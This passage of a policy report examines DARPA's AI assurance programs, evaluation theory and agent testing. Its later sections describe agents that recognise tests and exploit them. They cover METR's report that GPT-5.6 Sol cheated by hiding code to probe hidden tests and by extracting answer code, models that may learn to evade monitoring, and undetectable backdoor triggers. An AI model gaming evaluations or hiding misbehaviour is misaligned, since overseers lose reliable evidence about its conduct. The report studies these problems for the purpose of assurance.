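The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%, but it does not show whether the model can now translate a radio message. DARPA wants mathematics that relates loss to capabilities, and the relation may differ for every task. The equation also applies only to models trained in the same way on similar data. It does not predict the effect of later fine-tuning, which AIQ's evaluators plan to use to "close" their test models. Outsiders often can't apply it to commercial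 models because they don't know the models' size or training data.

### Latent skills and the shape of a class

Arora and Goyal's *A theory for emergence of complex skills in language models* (2023), which DARPA cites for classes of problems, is an attempt to supply the missing link. In their theory, understanding a piece of text takes several skills, such as arithmetic or recognising irony, and the skills combine at random. They call the skills latent because the theory does not require a list of them.

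If a model misunderstands 4% of texts and all skills are equally common, at most one skill in five can have an error rate of 20% or more, because a larger share would push the overall rate above 4%. Random mixing lets Arora and Goyal prove a tighter limit, because errors on a small share of texts cannot be concentrated in many skills at once.

They also derive how well a model should combine skills. If it fails at each of two skills 4% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will succeed at both 92% of the time. If its error rate on each skill falls to 2%, it will succeed at both 96% of the time, which was its earlier success rate on one skill. Under the scaling law above, a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the reducible loss. If errors of understanding fall in proportion, each tenfold increase should let a model combine twice as many skills at the same success rate.

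The assumption that skills are mixed randomly in training text is doubtful. Cooking terms often appear alongside quantities, but artillery calculations rarely appear in Pashto. A model can be good at each skill and bad at a combination it has hardly seen, and the armed forces are likely to need unusual combinations. The link between loss and understanding is also uncertain, because a model can reduce its loss just by getting better at punctuation.

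For the same level, DARPA also cites *Geometric anomaly detection in data*, by Stolz, Tanner and colleagues (2020), which presents a way to find places in data where smooth surfaces cross. An ant on a sheet of paper can move in two independent directions, but it has more where two sheets cross. If the points representing a class of questions lay on one smooth sheet, evaluators would have some reason to extend results from a tested question to its neighbours. A crossing would be a sign that two kinds of problem meet there. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee anything about the answers, though, because a model can still start failing partway across a sheet.

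### Optimal transport and transformers

For natural classes of problems, where the question is which architecture suits a task, DARPA suggests optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things at the lowest cost. Given depots with fixed stocks and bases with fixed needs, it finds the shipments *P* that minimise

Σ Pᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

where *C* is the cost of moving one unit from depot *i* to base *j*.

Attention is like a shipping plan because each token divides one unit of attention among all the tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first gives weights of 4 and 1 to the two tokens, and the second gives both a weight of 1. Ordinary attention divides each token's weights by their sum, so the first token splits its attention 80/20 and the second 50/50. In total, the first token receives 1.3 units and the second 0.7.

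*Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2022) also fixes the total attention each token receives. The method rescales the weights by giver and by receiver in turn until every token gives and receives one unit. In the example, this produces splits of 67/33 and 33/67. The result solves an optimal transport problem with an added term that rewards spreading attention more evenly. Sander and colleagues also observed that ordinary transformers move towards this balance during training.

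*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), which DARPA also cites, treats tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers, and proves that they cluster in the long run. If clusters form too early, the network may lose distinctions between words. A designer could use results like this to reject an architecture before spending money on training.

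To prove such theorems, mathematicians simplify the network. They leave out the layers between attention steps, which contain many of a transformer's parameters, and use the same simple rule for every layer. Real trained models may behave differently.

The approach is also of little help in answering DARPA's own example question, whether Llama or Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning. Both are transformers, but they differ in size and training text. An analysis of attention before training would not capture the effect of that text, which could decide the answer.

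### The teams and their results

Kitware says AIQ has "a large number of performer teams", but published sources link only a few researchers to it. The clearest case is *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), which acknowledges an AIQ grant to co-author Cengiz Pehlevan of Harvard University.

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a memory. In the simplest version, the new memory is the old one multiplied by a weight *w*, plus the latest input. Integrating the input means keeping a running total, which requires *w* to equal 1. If *w* is 0.99, only 37% of an input remains after 100 steps, and if it is 1.01, the input grows to 270% of its original size. A larger network has a matrix of weights, and a set of numbers called eigenvalues plays the role of *w*. The theory describes how the eigenvalues change during training. When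 the weights start small, learning reduces to the movement of a single eigenvalue that separates from the rest.

The mathematics can describe training in this detail because the network is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. The work may help theorists understand how networks learn to remember, but it does not address the 5% target, which requires predictions about models such as Llama that are neither linear nor recurrent.

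*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) is closer to AIQ's problem, although it is unclear whether AIQ funded it. Priebe, DARPA's source for the Lipschitz idea, co-wrote it. The paper is about text that transformers generate for use as data. Its "perspective space" is a map of models. Researchers make one by sending the same questions to several models, converting the answers into lists of numbers, and placing models with similar answers close together. They need only the answers, so the method suits AIQ's aim of assessing models without access to their internals.

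A Lipschitz bound on such a map could produce a prediction. Suppose a known model scores 80% on a test, and a new one lies 0.15 units away from it. If scores never change by more than 30 points per unit, the new model must score between 75.5% and 84.5%, so a prediction of 80% would be within five points of its actual score. An evaluator can estimate the 30-point limit from known models, but it may not hold for the next model.

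A fine-tuned Llama would probably lie near the original on such a map, so the evaluators' "closed" models would be good candidates for this method. But someone could fine-tune a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular code word. Its answers to ordinary questions would be almost the same as the original's, so the two would lie close together on the map and the method would not predict the misbehavior.

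Two other DARPA awards fit AIQ's subject, but it is uncertain which program funded them. University of Michigan's *$3 million DARPA funding for research on emergent capabilities in language models* (2025) reports an award to Wei Hu for mathematical research on how language models combine skills, the problem that Arora and Goyal address. Hu's collaborators are at Princeton and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, faculty there and at New York University are developing benchmarks to help guarantee the robustness and accuracy of language models. SRI's AIQ contract also rounds to $1.8 million, which may be a coincidence.

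It is unclear whether any AIQ team has met the 5% target on Llama or another of the named models.

### A test from outside the program

Researchers outside AIQ have built a benchmark for predictions of this kind. *PredictaBoard* (2025) contains the results of 38 open language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and 5,761 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It also contains MMLU-Pro results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Competitors train programs called "assessors" on some of the MMLU-Pro questions to predict whether a given model will answer a given question correctly, then test them on other MMLU-Pro questions and on all of BIG-Bench Hard. The paper cites DARPA's work among the research agendas whose methods the benchmark could test.

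Predictions for individual questions are more useful than a predicted average. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time. One assessor gives every question a 74% chance of a correct answer. Another gives half the questions a 98% chance and the rest 50%, and both figures are correct. The two assessors predict the same average, so they could do equally well on AIQ's target for specific problems. But an officer who can tolerate a 2% error rate could use the model for half the questions with the second assessor, and for none with the first. PredictaBoard measures this difference by counting how many questions an assessor must reject to keep errors below a tolerated rate.

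### MAGNET

Within AIQ, Kitware's toolkit, MAGNET, is meant to do the testing. It takes in an evaluation card and the data and models needed to check the card's claim, runs the models, compares the results with the claim, and reports whether the claim held. According to *MAGNET*, the aim is to let practitioners write down a claim and quickly test it on relevant benchmarks at scale.

A card for a scaling law might include the claim that the law can predict a large model's accuracy on arithmetic to within 5% from the results of three smaller models, if all four have the same training data. MAGNET would run the large model on thousands of problems and compare its score with the prediction. If the card omitted the condition about training data, a failed prediction would be hard to explain, and a successful one might not carry over to other models.

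Kitware designed MAGNET to work on text, images and combinations of the two, and to run on CPUs or GPUs, partly in the cloud. Kitware describes the theories under test as predictions about transformers. Stable Diffusion, the image generator on DARPA's list, is a different kind of model, so it is unclear how the program will cover it.

MAGNET will generate difficult problems, including some that a program chooses because models tend to fail on them. A failure on one of these can refute a claim about every input in a stated set. But these problems over-represent failures, so a probabilistic bound will still require questions drawn at random.

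When MAGNET was first described in late 2025, it was a prototype, and its code was under development at an anonymised address. In August 2026, Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) called it "our open source system". It is unclear how much of the planned system works, or whether anyone has used it to confirm or refute one of the program's theories.

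### Progress after one year

Patrick Shafto, AIQ's program manager, gave a keynote on the program on 10 July 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. In the abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he promised to "take stock of progress after one year" and to highlight promising directions towards guaranteed performance. He also wrote that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The 2024 solicitation made nearly the same diagnosis, so in his view a year of AIQ had not changed the general state of the field. The abstract gives no prediction errors and names no successful method.

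Kitware reports one result that Shafto described, recent work using AI to "autoformalize" theories, or translate them from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks line by line. Kitware expects the method to help researchers verify theories and build new ones from checked parts.

Lean could confirm, for example, that multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid Lipschitz bound for a network. This would catch mistakes in a long proof. But Lean cannot check whether nearby questions have similar meanings, or whether skills mix at random in real text. A translation into Lean can also state a slightly different theorem from the one the mathematicians intended, so somebody still has to compare the two statements. For AIQ, faulty proofs are probably a smaller risk than assumptions that do not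 fit large models.

The workshop shared AIQ's purpose, and several of its organisers, including Brian Hu of Kitware, are involved in the program. It was one of 44 the conference accepted from 247 proposals, and it displayed more than 100 papers. The schedule in *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (Hu, Bottman and colleagues, 2026) includes work by Priebe, Merrick Ohata and Hayden Helm. Most of the workshop's authors may have no connection with AIQ, so the number of papers indicates interest in the subject rather than output from the program.

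According to ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), the organisers wanted to replace measurement after the fact with advance guarantees of when performance carries over to larger models, shifted conditions or combined tasks. They planned a white paper with a checklist for designing benchmarks around theory, and a set of challenge problems. Shared problems could make it easier to compare results from the different kinds of mathematics AIQ uses. A bound on map positions and a theorem about skills start from different assumptions, and researchers can compare their value only if both predict results on the same questions.

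AIQ's first phase will probably run until about November 2026 and end with an evaluation and a workshop. In June 2026, DARPA's program page gave no results from the first phase and no decision on the second.

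## How far do these programs cover generative models and AI agents?

AIQ's tests end when a model has answered a question, but many newer systems also take actions. An AI agent built on a language model might read a supply officer's email, search a database, fill in an order form and send it, choosing each step based on the previous one. Among DARPA's assurance programs since 2022, only AI Forge clearly lists such agents among the systems to make trustworthy. It began in 2026 and had published no results by August of that year.

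### What each program set out to cover

In the table, "stated target" means that DARPA's documents name this kind of system among those the program should build, test or make trustworthy. "Incidental" means that such systems appear only as a tool, a possible component or one team's choice. The image column covers generative models that read or produce images, so it excludes a drone's object recogniser. The text column covers single answers, and the dialogue column covers exchanges over several turns.

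| Program | Text models | Image and multimodal models | Dialogue | Tool-using agents | Robots or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | Incidental | Incidental | Absent | Absent | Stated target |
| AI Forward's projects | Incidental | Absent | Stated target | Incidental | Absent |
| AIQ | Stated target | Stated target | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CLARA | Incidental | Absent | Absent | Absent | Incidental |
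| AI Forge | Stated target | Stated target | Incidental | Stated target | Incidental |

Several entries are matters of judgement. ANSR included language models because some teams chose to use them, as in Ctrl-G and the driving robot that wrote its plans with LLaVA. That robot is the closest ANSR came to an agent, but it had no software tools. In AI Forward, FACT was about dialogue, while EMHAT used generative models to imitate human teammates. FoundSci's "autonomous scientist" would have chosen its own experiments, much as an agent does, but DARPA wanted it to speed up discovery, not to show how people could come to trust such a system.

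CLARA's components include neural networks, so a team could use a language model as one of them. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes the call for proposals, where language models appear only as part of the industry approach that CLARA is meant to improve on. CLARA's only link to aircraft is through "kill webs", one of its possible uses.

AI Forge's challenges cover explanations of models that handle text, images and sound. They mention "other sensor streams" and physical harm, but no particular aircraft or vehicle. They address dialogue in the case of attackers who probe a system over many exchanges.

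### Why agents fell between AIQ and ANSR

AIQ's evaluators choose the questions, and a model's answer to one does not change the next. But what an agent sees at each step depends partly on its earlier actions. If it opens the wrong file at the third step, it may spend the rest of the task in situations the evaluators never tested.

Accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor predictor of success on a whole task. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, it will succeed 82% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will succeed 98% of the time. The two results are 16 percentage points apart, about three times the margin in AIQ's target if the 5% means percentage points.

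Evaluators could instead treat each complete run as one question, with success or failure as the answer. AIQ's target would then apply to agents without any change to its mathematics. But checking a prediction to within five points took about 300 questions in the earlier example, and 300 four-hour runs would take 1,200 hours of computing. Evaluators could run many of them at once.

A success rate also doesn't show what an agent did during the run. An agent might order the right spare parts and, while doing so, send an outside supplier a list of the units that need them. A test that checked only the order would count this as a success. To catch the disclosure, evaluators would have to score the agent's actions as well as the outcome, which requires a specification of what the agent must not do.

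ANSR covers long sequences of actions and has specifications for them, but its drone flies a surveillance mission that people define in advance. Its actions are movements that engineers can model, and rules such as staying ten metres from buildings apply throughout the flight. An agent working on an office computer can do anything its user's account allows, and the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. For example, deleting a duplicate file is harmless, but deleting the only copy is serious. ANSR's proofs depend on the defined mission, so DARPA could not have extended the program to office agents without giving up much of the method.

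Timing also played a part, since DARPA published the ANSR solicitation five months before ChatGPT came out, when few people used language models for work of this kind. Timing is a weaker explanation for AIQ, because by 2024 DARPA was already describing AI's planning ability as near-human.

### The models of 2024 and the systems of 2026

The models that DARPA listed for AIQ, from Llama to Stable Diffusion, are now far behind the best ones. Evaluators can easily fix part of this problem because they may also use newer open models. For example, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

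Newer models also bring problems that a longer list would not solve. In its June 2026 challenges for AI Forge, DARPA writes that scientific models are beginning to surpass human experts and that some capable agents learn they are in a test and exploit it. If no expert can tell whether an answer is right, an AIQ prediction can't be checked against a measured score.

An agent that recognises tests causes a different error. It could behave equally well on the questions AIQ's evaluators hold out and on the rest, because it recognises both as tests. A method could then predict every held-out score accurately and still be wrong about how the agent behaves in use.

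### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The mandate for AI Forge came from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led technology program to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. The plan named as partners the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests commercial AI models. The sentence DARPA quotes from the plan sets no budget, deadline or measure of success.

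DARPA then held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA says the participants reached consensus on the problems. It drew on their ideas, the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan to develop 15 challenges, which it published on 1 June. It then invited universities to describe how they could contribute. In AI Forward, by contrast, researchers had proposed the ideas.

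The change connects the work more closely to the systems companies are building and the uses agencies have in mind. It also gives the companies influence over how officials will judge their products. DARPA presents this as an attraction, telling companies they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A company could reasonably want good tests, but it also has an interest in tests that its own models pass.

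DARPA's reason for funding this work is that the problems lack an immediate commercial payoff. That is convincing for problems such as keeping an agent from moving information between classification levels. It is less convincing for agents that fail halfway through long tasks, because companies that sell agents lose customers when the agents fail. Those companies may still not provide evidence of reliability that outsiders can check.

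The 15 challenges fall into three "thrusts" of five. Interpretability is about making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control is about making systems reliably do what people intend and allowing people to correct them. Adversarial robustness is about keeping systems working under deliberate attack, including through poisoned training data or by other AI systems.

### Explaining what an agent did

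Most interpretability research on language models studies why a model produced a particular text. DARPA wants to know why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. An agent sets intermediate goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates a stored memory, and a mistake in any of these can cause harm much later.

Suppose an agent manages supplies at a base and takes 200 steps over a week. At step 40 it reads "100 boxes of 24 filters" and records 100 filters in its memory. At step 200 it orders 2,300 filters that the base already has. An explanation of the last step alone would be that the memory showed a shortage, which is true but does not help anyone prevent the error.

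One of DARPA's challenges is to find such causes without access to the model's internals. A simple method would be to save the agent's state after each step and rerun the task from different points. If restarted after step 40, the agent would nearly always repeat the bad order, because the wrong number is already in its memory, but if restarted before step 40, it would usually read the label correctly. Engineers could begin at step 100 and halve the range each time. Eight restart points would be enough to find one faulty step among 200. With ten runs from each point, that is 80 runs, compared with 2,000 for testing every step.

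This only works if one step caused the failure and engineers can put everything back as it was. They can do that in a simulator, but in a working supply office they cannot withdraw the emails the agent has sent or make a supplier forget an order. DARPA also considers failures caused by a gradual drift in behaviour rather than a single step. For systems already in use, it therefore wants tools that monitor the agent continuously and keep a verifiable record, so that operators can later analyse an error and decide who or what was responsible.

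Restarting the agent shows where the error entered but not what in the model produced it. In a separate challenge on "auditable autonomy", DARPA asks for methods that reconstruct an agent's internal state and show operators how far ahead it is planning. When a monitor detects unusual behaviour, the tools should produce hypotheses that engineers can test. DARPA suggests looking for "fingerprints" of common failures. For instance, one fault might typically appear as a failed command that the agent repeats several times before reporting success. Researchers might also trace a behaviour to a particular part of the model's training.

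DARPA warns that automatic tools may produce fluent explanations that do not match what the model did, and that people will trust them too much. The FACT research on wrong explanations gives some reason for this concern. An explanation is better evidence if it leads to a testable prediction. If the tool attributes the bad order to the agent's misreading of the label, then correcting that one entry in memory should prevent the order. If the agent orders the filters anyway, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

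DARPA applies the same standard to explanations based on a model's internals. It says many current methods show only that some feature was associated with a decision, and it wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision and how they will behave under stress. With that knowledge, an assurance case could cover situations nobody has tested. DARPA calls the academic work behind this promising but still at the proof-of-concept stage.

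### Tests that predict how an agent will perform

The other challenge closest to AIQ is "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance". DARPA says that today's benchmark results do not credibly predict performance in real use, which is nearly the same diagnosis it made in 2024.

DARPA's proposed remedy here is testing rather than a mathematical theory. It asks for test environments that react to the agent, as a real office or battlefield would, and for testers who intervene. They might cut a connection, change an instruction halfway through, or feed the agent conflicting reports and watch what it does. DARPA also wants estimates of the risk of rare, catastrophic failures instead of average performance. AIQ's 5% target does not cover that risk.

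Intervention can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed to measure rare failures. Suppose the connection drops during one supply order in 1,000, and the agent then sends the order twice in 10% of cases. Testers running ordinary tasks would see the fault about once in 10,000 runs. If they cut the connection on purpose in 100 runs, they would see it about ten times. Multiplying that 10% rate by the known frequency of dropped connections gives the overall rate of one in 10,000.

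The calculation requires testers to know how often connections drop in the field and to think of cutting the connection during testing, and they may do neither. A fault that appears only when two units use the same name for different warehouses would stay hidden until someone tested that case. The result is therefore an estimate of the risk from failures that testers imagined, and the total risk could be higher.

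Agents that recognise tests are a harder problem. It also concerns DARPA's partner at NIST, which has written about cheating in agent evaluations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and never breaks the rule in those. Testers would see violations in only 0.5% of runs, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 runs. If they saw none, they would conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb for the fuses, that the agent breaks the rule less than 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. More runs would reveal that violations occur, but the estimate would settle at 0.5%.

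DARPA's answers are benchmarks that change faster than agents can learn them, realistic scenarios, and testers who look specifically for deception. These should make tests harder to recognise. But nobody can be sure they have succeeded, because an agent that behaves well only because it has recognised a test looks the same as one that would behave well anyway. This may be why DARPA treats predictive evaluation as one part of a larger assurance case, alongside interpretability, monitoring and limits on what the agent can do. If the test results are misleading, other evidence may still reveal the problem.

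Guarantees play a much smaller part here than in AIQ. DARPA asks for "rigorous, empirical evidence" about agents and sets no numerical target for the prediction error. This makes success harder to judge than in ANSR or AIQ, but DARPA avoids promising more for agents than anyone knows how to deliver.

### The university projects

University teams will do the research in "Project Ventures" of up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information in June and described this as proof of urgent national demand. The responses show interest but not necessarily urgent demand, since answering took universities little effort and gave them a chance of funding.

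GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that 129 institutions take part in the forum DARPA set up to run the projects. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. Riverside Research handles submissions and contracts. It passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. National laboratories cannot take part. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences so that companies and agencies can use them.

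In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing. For one year, that is slightly more than SRI's average annual funding under ANSR. According to a War Department release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, AI Forge has $40 million under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the first round's cap.

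Access to frontier models could matter more than money. Universities rarely have the computing power to train such models, and DARPA promises access to models and computing on that scale. In the first round, access is through the cloud, and teams estimate the computing or model credits they need. It is unclear whether they will be able to inspect the models' parameters or only send prompts and read the answers. Teams with only prompts could still study failures that develop over long runs by restarting an agent from saved points, but they could reconstruct internal states only in open models and would have to hope that the findings carry over.

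The process GovSignals describes also lacks the separate testers that ANSR and AIQ have. It ends with each team demonstrating its own results to the governing council. The council could arrange tests itself, but a demonstration alone would be weak evidence because the team chooses what to show.

The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In August 2026 the company's site showed no active projects, and neither DARPA nor the forum's operators appear to have announced any awards since.

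### The second set of challenges

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and a second set was out by October 2026. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth thrust, AI Assurance. The interpretability and robustness thrusts now have two challenges each, and control has three. GovSignals presents the list as coming from a DARPA report, but DARPA's program page still listed only the original three thrusts on 24 October.

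The assurance thrust has two challenges. One is to verify the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise, which the June list had placed under interpretability. The other is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time". Suppose the Army approves an agent in March based on 300 test runs, and the supplier updates the underlying model in May. The runs tested only the March version, so someone has to decide which to repeat and whether soldiers may use the agent in the meantime. ANSR and AIQ do little to address this problem, since each mainly assesses a system as it is when tested.

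The new interpretability challenges are to predict emerging failures and to establish what caused them. Agent interpretability and predictive evaluation no longer have their own challenges. Judging by the titles, DARPA has shifted its emphasis from forecasting an agent's performance before use to noticing trouble early and keeping the evidence up to date. This aim is more modest and probably more achievable for systems that change every few months. A year-long project chosen under the June list will finish after DARPA has rewritten the list at least once.

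CAISI, one of the program's partners, has also changed its name. On NIST's website, it is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change probably follows a late September 2026 executive order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Under the order, the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new name does not imply that the center tests a different kind of system.

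The center's leadership may change more than its work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. The center leads unclassified evaluations of whether commercial models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Those evaluations look for dangerous abilities, but a commander deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know how often it will fail at its job.

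## Can such guarantees hold for open-ended frontier systems?

Nobody can currently guarantee everything a frontier system will do when people give it open-ended tasks. Engineers can make narrower guarantees, for example that a program the system wrote will sort a list correctly, or that the computer running the system will refuse certain connections. Researchers disagree about how far these narrow guarantees can grow and whether they would ever cover the most serious dangers.

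### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee needs a specification, a description of the situations it covers, and a model of the system that engineers can reason about. The traffic lights at the crossroads had all three, but an agent that writes code and uses the internet has much less of each. For example, an officer in an Army maintenance office might ask such an agent to write a program that collects delivery dates from suppliers' websites and warns of late parts. The agent would search the web, run its own code and install other people's software when it needed to.

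A computer could check fairly reliably whether this agent follows the rule "never send these stock figures to a supplier", but not "do nothing harmful", because harm depends on facts outside the office. For example, a question about desert air filters might reveal where a unit is going. Engineers could track the number of complaints instead, but the agent could keep that number down by deleting them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by 17 researchers, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that such substitutes often stop tracking harm once a system optimises for them. A capable planner therefore needs a more accurate specification than a weak one.

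The situations the maintenance agent could face are even harder to describe. The ANSR drone has a map and a limit on wind speed, but the agent could encounter any web page, software package or email reply, including text written to mislead it. Its own actions also change what it encounters next. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that distribution shift will happen, partly because powerful AI systems will themselves create unprecedented situations.

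Engineers can use the network's parameters as a model of the system, but they can prove very little about them. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, said that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Engineers can simplify the problem by assuming that the computer calculates with exact numbers, but he considers the resulting conclusions irrelevant to the real system, because the computer rounds its numbers.

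Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each requirement on a scale. The maintenance agent would probably rank low on all of them:

| Requirement | What the agent would probably have | What a much stronger approach would have |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI model | Formal rules whose every part people have audited |
| Situations covered | Assumptions implicit in the training data | A cause-and-effect model that experts have audited |
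| Checking | Standard tests and automated attempts to make the agent fail | A proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Testers can count failures without understanding the network, but they need a very large number of trials to confirm that failures are rare. By the rule of thumb for the fuses, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to conclude that it is below one in a million.

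A single failure increases the number of trials needed. Testers who see one failure in 3,000 trials can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.16%. To support a claim of 0.1%, they would need about 4,700 trials in total with no second failure. They also cannot fix the fault and discount the failure, because the repaired agent is a new system and testing must start again.

If the maintenance agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its actions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 actions. To keep the risk for the whole task below 1%, it would have to make one less than about once in 100,000 actions.

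The scale of use also matters. If the armed forces ran 10,000 such tasks a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the expected rate is below one failure a year, testers would need to run about 11 million tasks without a failure. At an hour each, that would take 1,250 years of running time, or 15 months with 1,000 copies working in parallel, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

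People often underestimate how much testing such evidence requires. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. A vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure, so the evidence supports the claim with only 63% confidence. The claim also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

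The same arithmetic applies to proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that a system will obey a rule for *n* steps, where the model of the world behind the proof has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The rule will then hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and the task has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37%. The real probability may be much higher, because an error in the world model need not lead the system to break the rule. But even a perfect proof guarantees only 37% unless someone shows, with real-world evidence, that the world model is more accurate.

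### Agents that recognise or exploit tests

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. An agent that recognises tests may behave differently, and one that exploits a flaw in a test gets a high score without doing the task, so the score does not measure its ability.

A 2026 evaluation shows how much exploitation can distort a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is the time people would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate, not how long the agent keeps running.

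GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to find out what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

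| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of these treatments shows whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not, and scoring it as success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which made the interval so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust, so it judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

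AIQ's target requires a measured value to compare with the prediction. Here the measured value changed by a factor of at least 24 depending on the scoring rule, so a prediction "within 5%" would be meaningless until evaluators agreed on the rule. An evaluation card like the one Kitware is building could record that agreement, but only for kinds of cheating that someone has already thought of.

Test recognition is harder to correct for. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such an agent may not change its behaviour as a result, and METR gives no estimate of how often this one did. But in the worst case, where an agent always behaves well in tests that it recognises, testers have to divide their bound on its failure rate by the share of tests that it does not recognise. If they run 3,000 tests without a failure,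 the bound is 0.1% before this correction. It rises to 0.2% if the agent recognised half of the tests and to 10% if it recognised 99%. If it recognised all of them, the tests support no bound.

To use this correction, testers have to know how many tests the agent recognised. They can count these by reading the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, and OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning. But the agent may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the count is a minimum.

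METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to hide it, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is weak when the worse behaviour includes skill at hiding. METR says it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks outsiders could not tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding better by testing the finished model before release. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

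METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to these weaknesses by proposing "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches to building systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach uses a safety specification, a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks whether the system satisfies the specification in that world model. In the strictest version, the verifier must approve every output before it takes effect.

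For the maintenance agent, the specification might require that no order exceed a budget and that no stock figures leave the office. The world model would describe the ordering system, including what happens if a supplier answers twice or not at all. When the agent proposed an order, the verifier would check every outcome the world model allows and block the order if any broke a rule.

The authors first point to the failures of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave and that is, for cryptographic reasons, practically impossible to detect. They use bridges to show how theory can help. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the mechanics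 better. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of theory.

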